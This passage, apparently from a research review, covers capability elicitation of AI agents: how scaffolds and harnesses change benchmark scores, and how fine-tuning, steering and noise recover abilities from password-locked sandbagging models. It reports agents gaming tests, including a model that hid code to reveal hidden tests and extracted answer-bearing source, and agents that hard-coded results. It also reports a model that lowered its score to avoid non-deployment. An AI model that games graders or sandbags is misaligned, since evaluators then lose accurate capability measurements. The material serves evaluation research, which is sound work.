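- The "all tools" scaffold added file editing, browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
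- The last version generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The GPT-4 base model, which had only been pre-trained, solved 5% of the tasks with the basic scaffold and a worked demonstration in its prompt. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had also post-trained, solved 30% with the basic scaffold. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold produced a gain of about the same size. METR's work on tools, prompts and the reward model then raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but both figures had a margin of error of 6 points and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

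Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain, performed noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. They did worse even though METR had adapted them, since ReAct performed very poorly until it could handle long outputs and commands that never finished. An evaluator who runs a popular scaffold unchanged can therefore create an elicitation gap by accident.

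METR said its estimates might be too high because it had chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents and had included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent solved at least one of their tasks. This selection probably exaggerated the differences. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may understate what that model could do.

There are also reasons to think METR's results may understate the possible gains. OpenAI may have done less to improve its models on especially dangerous tasks, which would leave more for outsiders to gain there, and METR's tasks weren't of that kind. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's API, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents. With equal work, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have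 done better, which would have narrowed the gap between the two models and made METR's gains look larger by comparison.

METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it, and that large gains are hard to get after that. The first conclusion has much stronger support than the second. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight in the total score, so the study is weaker evidence about long computer tasks, which have since become the main concern.

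### Comparisons of scaffolds with newer models

METR kept using simple scaffolds of its own, and critics asked whether specialised coding products would do better. METR (2026) tested this in February with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It compared them with two of its own scaffolds:

- ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats.
- Triframe uses several copies of the model for each action. One gives advice, some propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated action.

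The comparison used the 50% time horizon from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. AISI's measure of progress is similar but uses a success rate of 80%.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed its time horizon with Claude Code.

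The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because companies design them for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. METR also rescored some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks.

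Other tests have found larger effects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs independent benchmarks, reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by up to 11%, and the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI also reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade to its own scaffold in February 2026. These findings are compatible with METR's because METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, and time horizons have such wide error margins that its test could have missed a moderate difference.

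*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tried to isolate the scaffold's effect with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Starace, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses before collecting the data. The models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and file reading, up to three times with each of three scaffolds. One scaffold was ReAct, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out.

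On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's best scaffold beat its worst by 28 points after Starace removed runs affected by a software bug, or by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within Anthropic's range, the most capable model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

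ReAct had a web browser, whereas the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. This difference may explain part of Opus 4.7's large gap between ReAct and the other two. Starace also switched reasoning off in every model, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than it would be in normal use. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone produces one, and GPT-5.5's 6-point gap could be mostly due to chance.

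Chance affects all such comparisons. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. A new scaffold that scores 2 or 3 points higher in a single run may therefore be no better than the old one.

### Specialised scaffolds and reasoning effort

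*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of 2025, with 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. It compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general scaffold was usually cheaper.

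The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. A shared scaffold can therefore favour one company's models, just as a shared prompt can. Costs varied far more than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only 2 points.

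More reasoning effort often didn't help. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher setting, and accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 cases include ties. If effort made no difference, roughly half the comparisons would come out lower by chance. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small by current standards. Although the results are weak evidence that more reasoning makes agents less accurate, they are good evidence that evaluators can't assume the highest setting is the best.

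### Getting agents to use their budget

An agent may also stop before using all its resources. In a 2026 experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could submit batches of poems for scoring, up to a fixed budget of scores, and had to work out the judge's preferences from the results. With larger budgets, the agent used more scores but a smaller share of the budget, and it often stopped with most of a large budget left.

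The researchers tried general instructions and changes to the scaffold:

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging prompt | Told the agent that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible, and gave general advice on searching | Better results from each score |
| Hand-off | Replaced the agent after each submission with a fresh copy that received a summary and all the files | More searching and much better final results |
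| Frequent summaries | Shortened the conversation every 40,000 tokens | Similar to the hand-off |
| "Work harder" message | Sent the agent back to work after each submission | In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of useful ideas |
| Spending requirement | Allowed the agent to finish only after it had used 95% of the budget | The agent used up the budget on large, uninformative batches |

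Together, the prompt and the hand-off roughly doubled the final score at every budget. The encouragement also improved GPT-5.5's result. With a budget of 1,000 scores, adding one passage about learnability raised it from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale.

This gain is much larger than the one METR found in 2024, and it came from simpler changes. One possible reason is that developers train models heavily on coding problems with clear tests, but much less on long searches with noisy feedback. However, the experiment covered only one family of tasks, with five hidden judges. The prompt also included the true statement that an excellent solution exists, which a user with a real problem might not know. An evaluator who includes such a sentence measures what the agent can do when told the task is solvable. The hand-off adds no such information, but it uses more tokens, so part of its benefit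 comes from greater elicitation pressure.

A message demanding more effort, or a rule that forces an agent to use its whole budget, can increase the number of tokens or attempts without producing more useful work. The number of tokens or attempts in a report is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the evaluator elicited the ability.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Context management made an even larger difference in a widely reported September 2026 test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out its rules and goals, and solve it. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

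The dispute began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the low score to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

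OpenAI kept the reasoning between turns and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. The company had an obvious interest in the result, but the benchmark's organisers soon tested the explanation on a newer model.

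ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds on unpublished games. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The figures in brackets are the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
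|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from their respective columns. With the adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort mattered a lot in one scaffold and hardly at all in the other. ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

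Both measurements are reasonable. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and argues that a truly general AI should manage with it. The 62.7% score therefore reflects skill at both playing the games and writing notes for oneself. The 99.9% score with the adapter measures how well the model plays with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use it. This is the relevant score for a best-case test. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so the model had to discover the solutions itself.

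The Standard harness may still disadvantage some models more than others, especially those whose training relied on preserved reasoning. But if every company supplies its own adapter, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software. ARC Prize has decided to publish both results with clear labels.

Such figures are easy to misread without labels. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

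ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other programs for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

### The API, the provider and the computer

Some settings that affect scores do not appear in any description of the scaffold. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax claims that its model scores 23 points higher on tau-bench, a set of customer service tasks, through the company's own API than through the standard format most evaluators use. OpenAI claims that its newer API raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. Both companies benefit when evaluators use their preferred interface, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that such effects can be real.

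For open-weight models, results also depend on which company runs the model. Epoch AI found that some providers returned empty or shortened answers or allowed fewer output tokens than they advertised. When Epoch AI called one model on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning setting didn't reach Amazon, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. A reader would probably have concluded that reasoning didn't help that model.

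An agent's score can also depend on the computing resources it is given. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the available memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts.

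Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose because agents could use approaches that strict limits had ruled out. On a statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard Python packages and ran out of memory under strict limits before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Strict limits therefore favor the approach that uses less memory, although both can succeed when the limit is generous.

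Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard differences below 3 points with scepticism unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, so that these limits no longer affect the final scores.

### When an agent cheats

A capable agent with many tools and a large budget has more chances to solve a task, but also more chances to find a loophole in it. Exploiting a loophole is a form of over-optimisation against an imperfect grader. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One scaffold included worked examples taken from the test questions. The researchers noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and then excluded that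 scaffold.

METR (2026) faced the problem on a larger scale when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies to improve its result. In its ReAct scaffold, METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

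The same runs gave three very different 50% time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 attempts, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The differences were far greater for GPT-5.6 Sol because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which most affect a high time horizon.

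Each rule depends on an assumption that may be false. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly but found the loophole first. Excluding the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for abilities it may not have, because breaking into a grader takes a different skill from the software engineering the test is meant to measure.

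The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

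Elicitation can also change how often models cheat. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate. An instruction to get the highest score by any means might therefore raise both honest successes and cheating, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't separate them. The better remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Until then, evaluators can report the results under all three rules and explain how they looked for cheating, since undetected cases count as successes under every rule.

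## Fine-tuning experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

When a better prompt or scaffold raises a score, the evaluator still doesn't know how much ability remains untapped. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by hiding an ability in a model on purpose. They know how the model scores when the ability is available, so they can measure how much of it each technique brings back:

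share recovered = (E − L) / (P − L)

P is the score with the ability available, L is the score with it hidden, and E is the score after elicitation. If P is 85% and L is 25%, a technique that raises the score to 70% has recovered 75% of the elicitation gap. The share recovered can exceed 100%, since fine-tuning may also teach the model something new.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs for a task. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits that capability with some reasonable prompt, which is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. In a test of translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is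 reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary isn't. A capability is hidden from a person if a prompt that brings it out exists but the person doesn't know of one.

Under these definitions, a model doesn't possess an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, although anyone with the weights could make use of it.

The researchers locked and unlocked a model in four steps:

1. They took a capable model and, for most tasks, trained it further to get strong answers.
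2. They trained a weaker model to imitate those answers. It made real attempts at the task but often failed.
3. They trained a copy of the capable model on both kinds of answer. If the prompt contained a password, the copy learned to give the strong answer. Otherwise it learned to give the weak one.
4. They tried to bring back the strong answers without using the password.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most training prompts for weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one. The capable models had 7 billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test.

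### How many demonstrations fine-tuning needs

They first tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from GPT-4 or from the dataset.

| Task | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability | Best result compared with the password score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Close |
| MATH problems | Often one | Close |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | Often one | Clearly lower |
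| MMLU multiple-choice questions | A few hundred | Close |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers work better because each one contains more information and is harder to memorise. The correct letter in a four-option question provides at most two bits of information, while a full solution to a programming problem gives the model hundreds of tokens showing that it should now answer well.

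The remaining gap on code critiques came from the demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to produce the strong critiques, which gave better results than imitating the dataset's reference critiques. When they used the strong model's critiques as demonstrations, the score came very close to the password score. Evaluators of an ordinary model don't have such ideal demonstrations, so they could have a similar gap without noticing it.

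Poor demonstrations limited recovery more severely. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but usually stayed well below their scores with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

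They also checked whether further training of any kind would weaken the lock. Fine-tuning on the weak model's answers, which should have taught nothing useful, slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. This effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, so it explains only a small part of the main result.

### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems in a test. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and tested them on others. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, fully restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped unlock the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects varied more.

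Transfer also worked when each domain had its own password, which is more surprising because the model had learned to treat the domains separately. Perhaps training on correct biology answers mainly teaches the model to answer correctly in general. However, locks with several passwords were weaker from the start, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as with difficulty levels in mathematics.

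This suggests that demonstrations on harmless problems might be enough to elicit dangerous abilities for testing. But the transfer occurred between domains that were all locked, so every demonstration corrected an answer the model would otherwise have got wrong. Training on a task where the model already does its best may have no such effect.

### Reinforcement learning without good demonstrations

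Expert iteration was the simplest reinforcement learning method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried. In each round, the model wrote 640 answers, a scoring program picked the best 64, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. After 50 rounds, the model had written 32,000 answers.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code critiques if the locked model sometimes succeeded. It did worse on MATH because the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that was very bad at mathematics. When the researchers trained a model to output random tokens whenever the prompt lacked the password, the model produced no good answers for reinforcement learning to build on.

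The starting success rate matters because it affects how many correct answers each round produces. A model that solves 5% of problems produces about 32 correct answers in a round of 640, enough to fill half the training set. At a success rate of 0.01%, about 15 out of 16 rounds contain no correct answer. This is the exploration problem Hubinger described, in a setting where the researchers know that the ability exists. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often led to high scores in fewer steps.

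### A harder lock and more techniques

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. To make hidden abilities harder to bring back, it added circuit-breaking on top of ordinary password-locking. Password-locking trains only the model's output, while circuit-breaking also changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing.

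The models had hidden abilities in programming and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The prompting techniques included few-shot examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. The results depended on the task:

- On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the ability from both kinds of lock, but steering couldn't.
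- On programming with the harder lock, only fine-tuning worked.
- Combining techniques generally improved recovery.

Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever possible. If good demonstrations aren't available, they suggest anti-refusal training, which trains the model to comply with requests it would normally decline. If the evaluator can't train the model, they suggest combining worked examples with prefilling.

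*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several techniques on the Mistral models from the earlier study. "Base" and "instruct" are versions before and after training to follow instructions. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those in the last three rows are averages over five trials.

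| Technique | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-breaking, base | Circuit-breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

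With the ordinary lock, prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin. This seems to contradict the recommendation, but Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU rather than from the subject the models were hiding, and used only four in their main experiments. Greenblatt's team had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points across trials when they fine-tuned all the weights of the base model. The table is good evidence against relying on a handful of one-letter demonstrations, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning with plenty of relevant data.

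The study doesn't report scores with the password, so readers can't calculate what share of the ability each technique recovered.

### A second attempt at activation steering

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because it added a fixed vector instead of aiming for a particular value. They instead set the model's internal activity along one direction to a chosen value:

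h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal activity at one layer, and v is a direction of length 1 that separates answers given with the password from answers given without it. The formula replaces the component of h along v with t, its average value with the password.

In one small Qwen model, the average value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero would therefore leave this model locked, while setting it to 68 unlocks it.

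Le and colleagues tested the technique on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Each figure is the average share of the gap that was recovered.

| Technique | Lowest of the eleven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the value to t | 94% | 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Setting the value to zero | 6% | 101% |
| Random noise in the weights | 0% | 3% |

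The technique also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on Hofstätter's two password-locked Mistral models, and 44% on a Gemma model. On programming tasks, it recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised in code, but only 39% on a general model.

These results refute the claim that steering can't work on multiple-choice questions, but they don't make steering a substitute for fine-tuning. To find v and t, Le and colleagues needed recordings of the model's activity with the password, and an evaluator who has the password can use it directly. Recordings from harmless science questions were enough to recover about 90% of the hidden knowledge about dangerous subjects, but those recordings were made with the password. Without it, the technique recovered only about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which are usually easier to get than examples of the model already doing its best.

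Circuit-breaking, the harder lock, gave less consistent results. Le and colleagues built their own version, and none of their techniques, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. This conflicts with Hofstätter's finding that fine-tuning worked. The two studies may have produced locks of different strengths, so a claim that a technique "beats circuit-breaking" depends on the particular model.

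On one of Hofstätter's circuit-broken models, the new steering technique's measured success depended on the scoring method. The technique seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But much of the text was incoherent when the model wrote freely, and the technique recovered only 35% of the gap when they required coherent answers.

### Results on larger models

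*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by AISI and its partners on locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the models in the original study. They found that fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the test task restored full performance in every locked model, while prompting was unreliable.

Two less demanding kinds of training, anti-refusal training and training on other tasks, didn't restore the hidden ability, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found anti-refusal training useful on programming tasks. The failure of training on other tasks appears to conflict with the transfer that Greenblatt's team found, but Taylor's team used tasks on which the models weren't underperforming, so the demonstrations had no bad answers to correct. An evaluator who doesn't know where a model underperforms should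 therefore include demonstrations from the test task itself.

Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning raised the scores of some models with no deliberately hidden abilities, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that someone had hidden the ability.

Niyigaba and colleagues tested models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, leaving the weights unchanged. They instructed the models to answer wrongly and kept that instruction in place while applying each technique. The figures are percentages of correct answers on MMLU.

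| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five worked examples | Noise in the weights | LoRA fine-tuning on four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 33.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 | 40.7 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning raised every model's score substantially, even with four demonstrations. Worked examples were the best technique for Qwen3 but lowered Mistral's score. An evaluator who tested prompting only on Qwen3 might have trusted it far too much. Four demonstrations failed on the locked Mistral models, which shows that undoing a trained lock is a different problem from undoing a written instruction.

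Niyigaba and colleagues propose a technique to make better use of such small amounts of data. They compare how strongly a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, vary together when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. They switch off the heads whose links to related heads weaken most and train a small number of new parameters in their place. On Llama 3.3, this raised the average score only from 74.5% to 76.8%, but it cut the standard deviation across trials from 11.6 to 1.6 points. On the password-locked Mistral models, it scored about 52%, no better than the five worked examples.

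### Conflicting results for random noise

Adding random noise to the weights is attractive because it requires no demonstrations. The noise may damage the habit of underperforming before it damages the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested two password-locked models with 7 billion parameters. The best score with noise was 3.1 times the locked score in one model and 5 times in the other. Le's experiments, by contrast, recovered at most 3% of the gap.

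Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Tice and colleagues tried about a hundred strengths of noise with five random draws each and used the best result, which favours scores that are high by chance. Reporting improvement as a ratio can also make a small gain look large when the starting score is low. A model that rises from 4% to 20% has improved fivefold, but if it scores 84% with the password, it has recovered only a fifth of the gap between 4% and 84%.

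Luck probably doesn't explain everything, because the same search barely raised the scores when the password was present. Adding noise seems to defeat some locks but not others, so an unchanged score afterwards is weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

### Whether trained-in hiding is too easy to undo

A password lock is usually a small amount of training added to a model that already had the hidden ability. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's existing mechanisms only slightly. If so, a little more fine-tuning could easily reverse the lock, but it might not correct underperformance that developed gradually during a model's main training.

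Greenblatt and colleagues tested this objection by training small models that were locked from the beginning. The models had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. They learned to give the correct results with the password and, without it, to leave the digits unchanged for half of the 32 functions. For comparison, the researchers trained other models to do the task correctly before locking them.

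Models locked from the beginning could still be unlocked with a small number of demonstrations, though they needed two to four times as many as models locked afterwards to reach the same level of recovery. This result is useful but doesn't settle the question, because the models had only 18 million parameters, almost 400 times fewer than those in the main experiments. Among the models locked afterwards, those with more locking data were also harder to unlock, so the number of extra demonstrations needed could be higher after the much larger training runs of real products.

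The researchers also replaced the password with a broader difference between prompts. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English, but badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions restored its ability, so the result doesn't depend on using one odd sentence as a trigger.

They acknowledge two limitations that are harder to answer. They had trained the capable models on the hidden task itself, so good answers may have been unusually easy to recover. The locked models also imitated a weaker model's genuine attempts, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. An ability that nobody has trained or demonstrated might lack both advantages, so the researchers consider their results less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues likewise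 warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons.

Some later experiments came closer to hiding that arises without a password. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever a prompt suggested an evaluation. Their steering technique recovered 95% to 101% of the performance gap in three models that answered with a single letter. When they trained models to underperform in longer written answers, steering failed in three of four training runs unless it also damaged the models' writing. A steering direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model, so success against one kind of hiding doesn't guarantee success against another.

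Tice and colleagues report the case with the least artificial training. They told an unmodified Mistral Large to do its best on a mathematics test, but showed it a note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored too well. Its score fell, and adding noise to its weights raised it to about 1.5 times the lowered score, which they describe as full recovery. This is a single measurement in an invented scenario. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes models censored by their developers as another source of more natural cases.

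A technique that fails on password-locked models may still work on real hidden abilities. Noise, for example, recovered almost nothing from Le's eleven locked models but worked on Mistral Large.

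## Fine-tuning experiments on ordinary models

Researchers who use password-locked models, such as Hofstätter and colleagues, know in advance how well the model scores when it uses its hidden ability. Ordinary models have no such known score. If an ordinary model scores 25% on a four-option test before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

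Whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability, one the model has but doesn't show, or teaches a new one matters for risk. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Evaluators can't tell the two cases apart from scores alone, because in either case a model can start from the same score and improve with more data.

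Researchers have proposed several other tests, all of which can mislead.

| Test | Sign that training revealed the ability | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few examples are enough | The examples may teach only the answer format |
| Parameters | A tiny change to the weights is enough | The number depends on the training method |
| Information | A few bits are enough | Nobody can prove that they found the shortest route |
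| Transfer | Scores also rise on tasks outside the training data | A newly taught general skill would transfer too |
| Repeated sampling | The untrained model sometimes succeeds | Some successes are lucky guesses |

### How few examples are enough

One example can be enough if the model can already give several kinds of answer and the example only has to show which kind the evaluator wants. Donoway's team illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model might answer with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Teaching new knowledge usually takes more examples, because they have to cover all of it. If a task depends on 100 separate facts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover every fact.

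*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved, meaning they better predicted held-out text of the same kind. They had apparently learned to imitate R1's solutions without learning to solve the problems.

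Twenty-nine solutions can't contain much mathematics, so the large model must already have known most of what it needed. The small models' failure is harder to interpret, because they may have lacked the ability or needed more examples to show it.

### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, limited training to a set number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

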